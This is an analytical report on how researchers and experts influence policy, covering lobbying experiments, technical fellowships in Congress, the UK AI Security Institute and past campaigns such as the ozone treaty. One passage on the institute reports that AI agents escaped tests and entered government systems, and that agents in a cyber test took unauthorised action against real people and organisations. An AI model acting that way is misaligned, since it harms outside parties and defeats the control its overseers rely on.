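Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested briefings in the lower house of an unnamed Southern state. According to an interview in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Zelizer worked there for the Veterans Caucus, a group of legislators interested in veterans' issues, and gave the briefings in person. The experiment covered 76 legislators and 16 bills to help veterans. Each legislator got a briefing on four randomly drawn bills. The briefing explained the problem each bill addressed, its cost and how it would change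 the law. The caucus endorsed none of the bills.

Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences among bills and among legislators, Zelizer estimated that briefings raised the cosponsorship rate by 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.6 to 8.4). Each meeting covered four bills, so this is about one extra cosponsorship for every five meetings.

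The briefings increased cosponsorship most among legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with an average record of supporting those bills, a briefing roughly doubled cosponsorship, from 5.1% to 10.7%. Briefings had little effect on those who had little in common with the sponsor. This pattern is less certain when Zelizer uses only records from before the experiment. The pattern fits the subsidy theory, but it also fits persuasion, because people more readily believe those who share their aims.

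One bill contained a serious drafting error, and the briefing on it was critical. Legislators who heard the criticism were about 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer singled out this bill afterwards, so the result is only suggestive. Still, legislators seem to have responded to what they learned, since merely reminding them that the bill existed would be unlikely to reduce their support.

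*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes a similar experiment, run in the same legislature a year later, that compared the caucus staffer with an outside advocate. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who had interviewed legislators as host of a public-access television show. The researchers randomly assigned 24 legislators to the advocate, 29 to the staffer and 28 to neither. Both messengers gave the same information, in person, on four of 16 veterans' bills. The researchers then ran three more experiments in a Northern state, with professional lobbyists for colleges and universities.

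| Experiment | How the lobbyist sent the information | Sign of support | No information | From lobbyist | From staffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | In person | Cosponsoring | 16.3% | 13.5% | 26.7% |
| Northern state, 2016 | Email | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | – |
| Northern state, 2017 | Email and post | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | – |
| Northern state, 2018 | Email | Tweet | 0% | 0% | – |

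When Camp and colleagues compared briefed and unbriefed legislators on the same bill, the staffer's effect on support was 4.0 points. Without that comparison, the effect appears to be more than 10 points, but most of that was luck. Two of the 16 bills would have attracted many cosponsors without any briefings, and the draw happened to give the staffer more than a fair share of the briefings on them.

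That estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 10 and includes zero. The main evidence that staff briefings work is Zelizer's earlier experiment, which found an effect of similar size and measured it more precisely. For the advocate, the adjusted estimate was −1.2 points, with an interval from about −5 to 3, so an effect as large as Zelizer's looks unlikely.

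The results don't show that legislators trust staffers more than lobbyists. The difference between the two messengers, about 5 points, could also be chance, and there was only one person in each role. Camp and colleagues say they used the same staffer as the earlier experiment, which would mean that Zelizer, one of the study's authors, gave the briefings that seemed to work. They may have worked because he is good at briefing people, not because he was a staffer.

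The three Northern experiments are weaker evidence because they measured support by tweets, and few legislators tweeted at all. In 2016, legislators who received the lobbyist's fact sheet sent three tweets, while those who didn't receive it sent six. Every legislator in the 2016 and 2017 experiments was asked to tweet, so these two tested the effect of adding the fact sheet, not whether asking works. In 2018, nobody in either group tweeted. One legislator who received an email replied that they were on board and talking to the higher education chair. A lobbyist would presumably value that reply more than a tweet, but it didn't count as support.

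These experiments also provide little evidence about the subsidy theory. Legislators were chosen at random, while Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to choose strong allies. The experiments also began after the bills were largely written, when an ally has less use for help with drafting. The college lobbyist insisted on contacting a handful of party leaders regardless of the random assignment, so Camp and colleagues had to exclude them and couldn't measure the response of the people the lobbyist most wanted to reach.

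### Dinners and donors

Where a lobbyist meets a legislator may matter as much as the facts the lobbyist presents. *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which a lobbying firm randomly divided California's legislators into three groups. The firm asked one group to meet in a restaurant and another to meet at the Capitol, and did not contact the third. In both settings, the lobbyist asked legislators to publicly support the same state policy on social media.

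*When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' own summary in Good Authority, reports that legislators whom the lobbyist met socially gave that support over 25 percentage points more often than those in either other group. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points. The smaller figure may count everyone the firm invited and the larger one only those who came, but neither source explains the gap. Both effects are much larger than Zelizer's. The request was the same in both places, so better evidence can't explain the difference, though a longer conversation might. Social meetings were least effective with legislators whose politics were far from the group's.

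An AI safety group couldn't simply copy this in Washington. Congressional ethics rules generally bar registered lobbyists from buying meals for members or their staff, with exceptions such as some receptions. A researcher can still get to know a staffer over coffee if each pays for their own.

Getting a meeting with a senior person is hard, and being a campaign donor helps. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, worked with CREDO Action, a liberal advocacy group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. The group emailed 191 House members of one party who hadn't cosponsored the ban, asking each to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The group described them as donors in its emails to 64 randomly chosen offices and as constituents in its emails to the other 127.

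When the emails described the attendees as donors, eight of 64 offices (12.5%) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with three of 127 (2.4%) when they described them as constituents. The chance of getting any meeting barely differed, at 48.4% and 43.3%. Mentioning donations therefore affected whom the attendees could meet more than whether they got a meeting. The emails didn't say whom the donors had supported, so members may have been hoping for a donation rather than repaying one.

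Access of this kind is still far from a change in policy. Only nine members cosponsored the bill during the experiment, the same share of each group, and several of them had never answered the emails. Kalla and Broockman say nine is too few to reveal any effect on support. Hall and Deardorff suspect that a contribution mostly helps a lobbyist get a call returned by a lawmaker who already agrees, and that the lobbyist then uses the call to offer help. If they are right, a safety group with some donors among its supporters can reach senior allies this way but not convert opponents.

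### Do officials act on good evidence?

Legislators give up little by cosponsoring a bill. Two other studies looked at whether officials who could change a policy did so after seeing research on it.

In an experiment covering 1,818 Brazilian municipalities, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) invited the mayors of 881 to a 45-minute session at a convention for municipal governments, and 37.9% of them came. A presenter described several trials that had found that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. The average gain across all invited municipalities, including those whose mayors stayed away, was about 4 points.

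This is a large effect for one short talk, but reminder letters are cheap, Brazilian mayors have a good deal of power to introduce them, and a municipal association that the mayors knew organised the session. In a separate experiment, Hjort and colleagues found that municipal officials would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes. The officials put more weight on big studies than on small ones, but about a quarter didn't change their beliefs when they saw a result.

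American cities were less responsive, even to trials they had run themselves. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments deal with the public. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence only weakly predicted which ones. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that the cities adopted 25% of the changes even when the trial estimated a negative effect.

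The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a letter or message that the city already sent. Cities mostly dropped new messages after the trial. Cost doesn't seem to be the reason, because an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022), found the same pattern for electronic messages that cost nothing extra to send. The authors attribute the pattern to inertia, since staff repeat last year's routine and a change survives if it is already part of that routine. The researchers and practitioners they surveyed had expected evidence to matter more than it did.

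For AI policy, this suggests looking for an existing process to add to. For example, an agency that already collects reports of cyberattacks might add questions about AI systems more readily than it would set up a new reporting scheme, even if better research supported the new scheme.

### Would a briefing on AI work as well?

Zelizer's legislators were unusually easy to inform. The state had 579 registered lobbyists, and none of them represented a veterans' group. Only one of the 16 bills drew any votes against it. A briefing could make a difference because hardly anyone else was offering information. Thousands of federal lobbyists now work on AI, and a senator who hears from the researcher on Monday may hear the opposite from a company on Tuesday. Camp and colleagues add that party leaders, the press and constituents all press legislators too, and these influences can't all have large effects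 at once. (Whether calls from constituents move lawmakers more than experts do is a separate question.)

Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on a subject as prominent as Obamacare. Whether to regulate frontier AI may already be that prominent, but much of AI policy isn't. Few voters will ever have an opinion on how a bill should define a serious incident, or on which office should receive incident reports. Lerner expected lobbying to work better on low-salience issues like these, and briefings on them are probably the closest thing in AI policy to Zelizer's briefings.

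Public disagreement between experts is a bigger problem. The presenter in Brazil could cite several trials that pointed the same way, but nobody has comparable trials of an incident-reporting law. Well-known AI scientists also disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, so a lawmaker can easily find a distinguished expert for either view. If lawmakers mostly take in what suits them, as those in Zelizer's study did, more briefings could strengthen support among the researcher's allies without persuading anyone else, and leave the two camps further apart.

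Experts who disagree about catastrophe can agree that a bill's definition covers the wrong systems, or that a proposed test doesn't measure what its name implies. The flawed bill Zelizer studied suggests that lawmakers will act on a specific fault, even in a bill they would otherwise support. A researcher who points out mistakes in both safety bills and the industry's bills may annoy some allies, but would give everyone else more reason to trust them.

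AI companies also have an advantage because they hold much of the relevant knowledge. A developer knows how it trained a model, what its internal tests found and what a new rule would cost it, and outside researchers often can't check what it says. A senator has good reason to discount claims from a company with money at stake, but may have no other source. Fellowships that place technical staff in government are partly an attempt to give officials knowledge of their own, as are public institutes that test models.

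Safety groups sometimes hope that their independence will make up for this, but it may get them a hearing without making their briefings persuasive. Hall and Deardorff cite evidence that citizen groups have a reputation for accuracy, and that the press treats their research more favourably than research from interested companies. But the veterans' advocate in Camp and colleagues' experiment wasn't a highly paid lobbyist, knew the legislators well, and still had no detectable effect on them. Safety groups also have interests that a sceptical lawmaker can point to, such as donors with strong views or funding from an AI company.

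Even if Zelizer's 5-point effect applied in the US Senate, briefing all 100 senators on a bill would produce about five more cosponsors, most of whom were probably inclined to vote for it already. That could help a bill get noticed, but it wouldn't bring many votes from the other side. A researcher with time for one meeting should probably see the bill's sponsor, preferably one with some power over a committee, and preferably before the text is final. This advice rests on theory and on how experienced lobbyists behave. No experiment has measured what a committed ally does with this kind of help.

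## What do technical specialists achieve inside government?

A fellowship gives a lawmaker far more help than a briefing does, because the specialist works for them full-time, usually for a year, at someone else's expense. Many fellows go on to careers in policy, but nobody has shown how often they change a decision during the fellowship. Britain went further and hired AI researchers as civil servants. Their institute has found faults in AI models before release and has won the prime minister's attention, but it can't make a company hand over a model.

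### How a placement works

Suppose the researcher who wants AI developers to report serious accidents applies for a fellowship. A nonprofit selects and trains the fellows and usually pays them, so the host office gets their work for free. TechCongress places technologists in Congress, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places specialists in AI and biotechnology across Washington. Both rely on donors. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) runs a much older programme. Scientific societies pay for many of its fellows in Congress, while federal agencies usually pay for the fellows they host.

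In a job notice, TechCongress (2026) says its fellows work with it to choose a member of Congress or a committee, then report to a senior staffer such as the legislative director. It says they write letters and memos, do research and staff hearings. TechCongress sends equal numbers of fellows to Democratic and Republican offices. A fellow may get to draft an incident-reporting clause, but only if the staffer wants one, and may well spend a month on data privacy or energy policy instead.

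Most figures in the table below come from the programmes themselves. The data on TechCongress fellows are from its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) and *Where They're Serving*, and the size of the AAAS class is from its *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026). Horizon's claim about its alumni appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), and its other numbers are from Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). The pay figures are from *Horizon Fellowship* and *Science & Technology Policy Fellowship Grant*, both in the grant directory Grantable.

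| Programme | Size of a recent class | Length | Yearly pay | Total so far | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | 15 (2026) | About a year | – | 130 fellows by December 2025 | 35 became full-time congressional staff |
| Horizon | 27 (2025) | Up to two years | $113,000, or $75,000 for junior fellows | Over 150 people, across all its programmes, by December 2025 | Over 90% of alumni took full-time jobs in policy or government |
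| AAAS | 148 (53rd class) | One year | $99,000 to $129,000 | About 4,000 fellows and alumni | – |

Horizon and TechCongress measure retention differently, so Horizon's apparently large lead is not a like-for-like comparison. Horizon's 90% covers any full-time job in policy or government, while TechCongress's 35 are only those who became congressional staff. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a funder's case for giving to the programme, put the share who stayed in policy and public service at 100%, presumably when there were fewer alumni. One of TechCongress's 35, Connor Sandagata, now advises Senator Cynthia Lummis on AI, export controls and permits for data centres.

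Neither figure shows what the fellowship added. People who compete for a year-long placement in Washington tend to want a career there, and some would have found one without the fellowship. A fairer test would be to check how many of the applicants who narrowly missed out were working in policy five years later.

A Horizon fellow can receive up to $134,000 in the first year, including health support, training money and relocation. At that rate, the $500,000 that paid for the researcher's think-tank proposal would fund nearly four fellows for a year, not counting the cost of selecting and training them.

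A fellow is close to a pure legislative subsidy. In the hypothetical office from the last section, the staff of the bill's sponsor spent 60 of their 100 weekly hours on AI. If the office still spends 60% of its time on AI after a fellow joins to work on it for 40 hours a week, the AI total rises to 84 hours rather than 100, because colleagues shift to other issues. The donor has then funded 40 hours of AI work but increased the total by only 24.

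### Contacts are worth more than knowledge

A researcher finishes a placement with a better understanding of how Congress works and with contacts there who will return a call. Economists have studied lobbyists' fees to find out whether clients pay for the knowledge or the contacts.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When the senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact in power but keeps the same knowledge of policy, so a sudden fall in revenue measures what the contact was worth. Revenue fell by 24%, and by more when the senator had been more powerful. *The Power of K Street*, an earlier summary by the same economists, put the typical loss at $177,000 a year and found that it lasted at least three years.

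The other 76% of the revenue could come from expertise, but also from other contacts or clients who don't bother to switch. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tried to estimate the monetary value of both contacts and knowledge, using records of about 37,000 federal lobbyists from 1999 to 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if they worked on a narrow range of issues.

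Lobbyists followed the politicians they were connected to when those politicians changed subjects. If a member moved from a health committee to a defence committee, lobbyists who had donated to that member became more likely to lobby on defence. Depending on the statistical controls, a connection raised the overlap between a lobbyist's work and the politician's new subjects by 17% to 77%. A lobbyist hired only for their knowledge of health policy would have had little reason to switch.

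Clients paid 8% to 10% more for lobbying by a team with a relevant connection, and 3% to 5% more for a team with a relevant specialist. On an average contract report of $63,200, that is roughly $5,000 to $6,300 for the connection and $1,900 to $3,200 for the specialist. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated the value of individual lobbyists instead of teams, the premium for specialists disappeared.

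Knowledge seemed to help lobbyists reach the other party. About 17% of the non-specialists connected to a politician belonged to the opposing party, and the share was 9 percentage points higher among specialists. Politicians may be more willing to hear from an opponent who knows the subject, which would help a safety researcher who needs votes from both parties.

Specialist lobbyists couldn't charge more when Congress took up their subject, because generalists began lobbying on it too. Something similar may be happening in AI, since few of the lobbyists now working on it are likely to have trained as AI researchers.

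These studies measure what clients will pay, not what changes policy. The "specialists" in them are lobbyists who work on few subjects, not scientists, and Bertrand and colleagues noticed that big lobbying firms employ few people with technical training. People who have trained a large AI model may be much scarcer than these specialists. Even so, a technical fellow probably arrives in Washington with expertise and leaves with some contacts, which clients pay more for. Contacts in a senator's office lose value when the senator retires, so a programme takes less risk by spreading its fellows across both parties and many offices than by placing them with a few powerful members.

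A fellow also has the advantage of working inside the office, which a lobbyist can't buy. Camp and colleagues' briefings seemed to work when a staffer gave them but not when an outside advocate did, though the difference could be due to chance.

### The dispute over who pays

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, lead on AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows in the office, according to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter about the story (Lazzaro, 2023). A fourth fellow worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal and had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments and on two committees that were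 helping to develop AI rules.

Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and critics feared that its fellows would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain the companies sooner. The story had good evidence of where the fellows sat, but much less of what they had changed. Blumenthal's plans even point the other way, since he wanted the government to license AI developers, which would have been a heavy restraint on his fellow's former employer. (Some critics of licensing think it suits big companies, because small rivals can't afford the paperwork.)

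Lazzaro overstates the secrecy by calling the influence covert. Horizon, the programme that had placed many of the fellows, lists them and their placements on its website, and Open Philanthropy published its grants to Horizon. The arrangement was also legal. Lazzaro traces it to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover fellows' salaries. But the critics had a point, because a voter reading a senator's bill had no easy way to learn who was paying one of the people who worked on it.

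Open Philanthropy replied that Horizon was a separate organisation. Horizon said that it pursued no policy agenda and didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. Both claims may well be true, but people who worry about AI risk are probably the most eager to apply, so the applicant pool may still lean toward that view.

In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO made the broader objection that it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Applied strictly, his rule would end most specialist fellowships, since few funders pay for an AI expert in Congress without caring about AI policy. Industry would lose fellows too. Two months after its first story, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies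 had paid for a group of AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Congress.

TechCongress has partly addressed the objection. It says it holds no policy positions, does no advocacy and applies a stricter standard of independence than congressional ethics rules require. A simpler remedy would be for each office to name its fellows' funders wherever it lists its staff. This would cost almost nothing and would apply equally to safety donors and technology companies.

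Demand for fellows seems to have continued despite the bad press. Vanderbilt University's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025) announced that AAAS was adding a group of AI fellows in Congress for 2026–27, along with placements in nonprofits, think tanks and private companies.

### How would anyone know that a fellow changed a decision?

It is hard to tell how much credit a fellow deserves for a bill, because an office that asks for an AI fellow is probably already planning to do something about AI. Suppose a researcher joins a senator's office as a fellow in January, and in June the senator introduces a bill with an incident-reporting clause. Without the fellow, the office might have taken the same clause from a think tank.

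Dated drafts of a bill would help show whether a fellow influenced it. If a clause is missing from the March draft, the fellow's memo proposes it in April and the May draft copies the memo's wording, then the fellow at least supplied the text. Showing that the fellow changed the office's decision also requires knowing what the office would have done otherwise. Before the fellow arrives, a programme could ask each office's legislative director to write down which AI bills the office expects to sponsor and what it wants in them. Comparing that list with what happened a year later would take little work and be more reliable than asking a grateful office afterwards whether the fellow was useful.

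Comparing many offices would be better in principle. More offices usually want a fellow than can have one, so a programme could choose by lottery among those that are a good match, then track the offices that got a fellow and those that didn't. But the study would probably need too many offices. Suppose 20% of offices without a fellow sponsor an AI safety bill and 30% of those with one do (both figures are invented). To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 290 offices in each group, and the total of 580 is more than the number of members of Congress. At 15 fellows a year, TechCongress would need about 19 years to place fellows in 290 offices. Researchers could detect smaller effects on more frequent outcomes, such as questions asked at hearings, but those outcomes matter less.

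The same comparison could test Politico's worry. If offices with fellows paid by safety donors sponsored different AI bills from similar offices with other fellows, the funding might have had an effect. If they didn't, there would be less reason for the critics' concern, but also less evidence that the donors' money had achieved much.

### Britain hires the researchers

The British government's specialists have left a longer public record. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. Hogarth's main problem was that the government employed almost nobody who had done research on the most advanced models. The taskforce, later named the Frontier AI Taskforce, recruited from universities and AI companies by offering early access to new models and direct contact with the prime minister.

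The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit on AI safety, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. By February 2024 it had taken on 23 more researchers and hired leaders from Oxford and the AI company DeepMind, according to the institute's posts. It had also started testing models before their release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco, near the companies whose models it tests. In late 2025 the UK government described the institute's testing team as the largest of any government-backed AI body in the world.

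In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with attracting top technical people despite paying less than private companies, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. Its clearest effect has been on products. When testers find a way round a model's safeguards, the developer can fix it before release without a new law. It is unknown how many of these vulnerabilities the companies would have found themselves.

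The institute's effect on policy is harder to determine. It was slow to offer advice, at least in public. When it published its first report on trends in AI in December 2025, it presented the findings as data for decision-makers and avoided calling them policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly.

By late 2026 ministers were relying heavily on the institute. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes measures the government announced on 12 October. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre would work out how to respond to serious incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The government would also consider using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to get serious AI incidents and near misses reported, much as the invented researcher wants. Most of this was a promise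 to look at options, and the details still had to go through Parliament.

The institute can easily be given too much credit for these measures, because there were many other reasons to act in 2026. AI agents had escaped from tests and got into government systems. In one incident, during a routine cyber test run by the institute, its agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published a report on the incident and tightened its security. Its openness may have helped its reputation, but the incident itself probably persuaded ministers as much as any of its test results did.

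On 29 November the AI Security Institute's two directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, and they published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Until then, Burnham's government had been more lenient on AI than the rest of Europe, according to Fischer-Nielsen (*De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, 2026). On the day the letter was published, Burnham told a committee of MPs that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries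 to reach a deal in 2027.

Burnham's office very likely knew what the letter would say and had begun preparing its response, because a prime minister doesn't usually produce an international initiative overnight. If so, the letter publicly backed a decision that was already in progress. The experts may have prompted that decision earlier, in private. Minutes of their meetings with Burnham's staff would be better evidence of their influence than the letter is. One of the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete, had advised Sunak on AI when Sunak was prime minister, so the institute had someone who knew Downing Street as well as people who knew the technology.

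Attention hasn't yet brought the institute any legal power. It can't compel a company to share a model, so it depends on the goodwill of the developers it examines, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think this access is under threat. A company that dislikes a result can be slower to share its next model. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of a power to compel access as one of ten gaps in British AI policy, along with the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous development or use. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. If Parliament made the institute a regulator, the institute could demand models, but companies might tell it less than they do now.

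### The American institute changes its name

The Biden administration set up a similar US AI Safety Institute inside the standards agency NIST, and in April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test models jointly and exchange staff. Later that year they tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute in 2024, about a tenth of what Britain had first promised its taskforce.

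In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus to national security and competition with other countries. Britain had made a milder change that February, replacing "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name. The two institutes still work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

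The American specialists thus kept a place in government under a president who had scrapped much of his predecessor's AI policy. They probably kept it because testing is useful to almost any administration, including one that mainly wants to know how far behind Chinese models are. An advocate who could offer only an argument for regulation would have had a harder time. But the administration chooses which questions the specialists investigate, and a test of whether a Chinese model can hack doesn't show Congress whether American developers should have to report their accidents.

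## What do earlier expert campaigns show?

AI policy is too young to show what experts can achieve over a decade or more, so people in the field often look to older campaigns. Scientists helped bring about a treaty to protect the ozone layer, cryptographers helped defeat a government plan for access to encrypted calls, and researchers with a foundation grant helped start a large programme to secure Soviet nuclear weapons. American environmental groups and their donors spent far more on a climate bill in 2009 and 2010, which failed. All four campaigns had capable experts and a policy window, a short period when events make a change newly possible. The failed campaign differed mainly in how much powerful companies stood to lose and how many votes it needed.

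### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were rising into the stratosphere. Sunlight would break them down there and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the theory, but many consumers stopped buying spray cans, and the United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

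The science then became less alarming for several years. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of eventual ozone loss from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. But in 1985, the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had dropped by more than a third, which no model had predicted. Around the same time, NASA and several international bodies brought together about 150 scientists for a joint assessment, so governments no longer had to rely on rival national reports. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s.

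Governments paid for most of the research. Chemical companies were the main opponents, but in September 1986 the American industry's lobby group supported international limits, partly because the evidence had grown stronger. An environmental group had also sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so American companies expected new rules at home, and a treaty would bind their European rivals too. DuPont, the largest producer, could also hope to sell substitutes. It had stopped developing them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and started again in 1986.

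Scholars disagree about how much credit the experts deserve. The political scientist Peter Haas attributes much of the outcome to an "epistemic community", a network of specialists who agree on what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what governments should do. In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), Haas argues that its members informed governments and CFC manufacturers, helped them write their policies, and influenced when the rules came and how strict they were.

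This argument is partly circular. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the network Haas described, lists Molina and Rowland but also Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. A community that includes the people making policy is bound to influence policy. A more useful question is what persuaded officials like Benedick. In his history, *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), Benedick gives science a leading role, alongside American leadership and skilful diplomacy. He also says that negotiators set aside the Antarctic ozone hole because nobody had yet established its cause. Karen Litfin, in *Ozone Discourses* (1994), doubts that they could ignore it, and gives more credit to officials who presented uncertain science in a way that favoured early action.

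Falkner (2005) argues in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that companies were central to protecting the ozone layer, because ozone depletion could be solved with technology that they controlled. This explains why they could accept a treaty, but they had little reason to look for substitutes until scientists showed that CFCs were a problem.

Other researchers were already studying chlorine in the stratosphere, so somebody would probably have discovered the danger within a few years of 1974. The lawsuit would probably have led to some further American limits even without a treaty. The experts therefore most likely made the worldwide agreement earlier and stricter than it would otherwise have been. That was still valuable because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades. However, participants have written much of this history and may overrate their own part in it. They include Benedick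 and many contributors to the collection that Canan, Andersen and colleagues (2015) present in *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change*.

### The American climate bill

The campaign for the Waxman–Markey climate bill relied on the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), an alliance of environmental groups and large companies. By the end of 2008 it had 32 members, including five leading environmental groups as well as electric utilities, oil refiners and carmakers. Corporate and environmental leaders spent two years negotiating a detailed plan for tradable emission permits. Barack Obama's election then created an opportunity for legislation, since he supported a cap on emissions and his party controlled both houses of Congress.

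The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212, with eight Republicans in favour and 44 Democrats against. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the Democratic leader there gave up on it in July 2010 without holding a vote.

*The Too Polite Revolution* (Bartosiewicz and Miley, 2013) reports that most of the campaign's money came from a small group of hedge-fund owners and foundations. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2020) cites estimates that environmental groups spent nearly $100 million on the campaign.

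Nisbet, a communication scholar, argued in *Climate Shift* (2011) that the campaign didn't fail for lack of money. He estimated that national environmental groups spent $394 million on climate and energy in 2009, compared with $259 million for the conservative groups and trade associations opposing them. He thought the campaign might have been the best-financed political cause in American history. He criticised its strategy, which major foundations had set out in a 2007 report, *Design to Win*. The report treated climate change much like ordinary pollution, to be solved with a price on carbon, and said little about developing new energy technology or about politics. Nisbet also blamed high unemployment for reducing public concern, and Al Gore's partisan campaigning for making climate a Democratic cause.

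Joseph Romm, of the Center for American Progress, attacked Nisbet's accounting in Grist's *Opponents of climate bill far outspent environmentalists* (2011). Nisbet had put lobbying budgets at $229 million for the bill's supporters and $272 million for its opponents. But the supporters' total included all lobbying spending, on any subject, by companies such as General Electric and BP. Without those companies, it fell to $12.8 million. Nisbet's $394 million figure was also partly guesswork, since he assumed that some of the largest conservation groups devoted 10% of their spending to climate and energy. Robert Brulle, a sociologist who had agreed to review the financial analysis, withdrew his name from the study.

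Nisbet warned that the lobbying totals showed each side's capacity to lobby rather than what it spent on the bill. He also noted that only 19% of the environmental groups' climate money was exempt from the limits on lobbying by charities, compared with about two-thirds of their opponents' money.

Romm's own claim that opponents outspent environmentalists eight to one on lobbying has a similar flaw. It compares the $22.4 million spent by environmental groups with the $175 million that the oil and gas industry spent lobbying on all subjects, and it leaves out most of the companies that backed the bill. Romm also worked for an organization that supported the bill.

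In *The climate lobby*, Brulle (2018) made a more careful count by searching lobbying reports for terms such as "cap and trade". He estimated that climate lobbying peaked at $362 million in 2009, more than 9% of all federal lobbying that year. Utilities, fossil fuel companies and transport companies spent far more than environmental groups did, but not all of them opposed the bill. Utilities that burned a lot of natural gas tended to support it, while those that burned coal tended to fight it. Nobody has established which side spent more in total, and the opponents could have done the damage that Meng and Rode estimated without spending more.

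Nisbet found that Gore helped his opponents raise money by announcing a large campaign budget, which should interest anyone planning a large AI campaign. In 2008 Gore said his group would spend $300 million over three years on persuading the public. A coal industry group used the publicity to raise more from its own members and built an advertising budget of $31 million. Gore's group spent only slightly more, $34 million, on advertising in 2009.

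In *Naming the Problem*, the political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) argues that the climate campaign failed because it relied on bargaining among insiders. She compares it with the campaign for Obama's health reform, which passed in March 2010. Health reformers had built Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions and community groups with partners across the country, on a two-year budget of $47 million. When a Republican won a Senate seat in Massachusetts in January 2010, the health bill nearly failed, and HCAN's local groups pressed Democrats to pass it. The climate campaign had paid for television advertisements and some field organisers, but it had no similar network.

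In Skocpol's account, the alliance with companies was also lopsided. A company could negotiate a favourable deal inside USCAP while belonging to a trade association that fought the bill. The environmental groups had no such fallback, so they kept making concessions. Brulle cites research by Grumbach showing that some companies belonged to both USCAP and a coal industry coalition, and that USCAP's companies stopped lobbying for climate legislation once they no longer faced the threat of a law.

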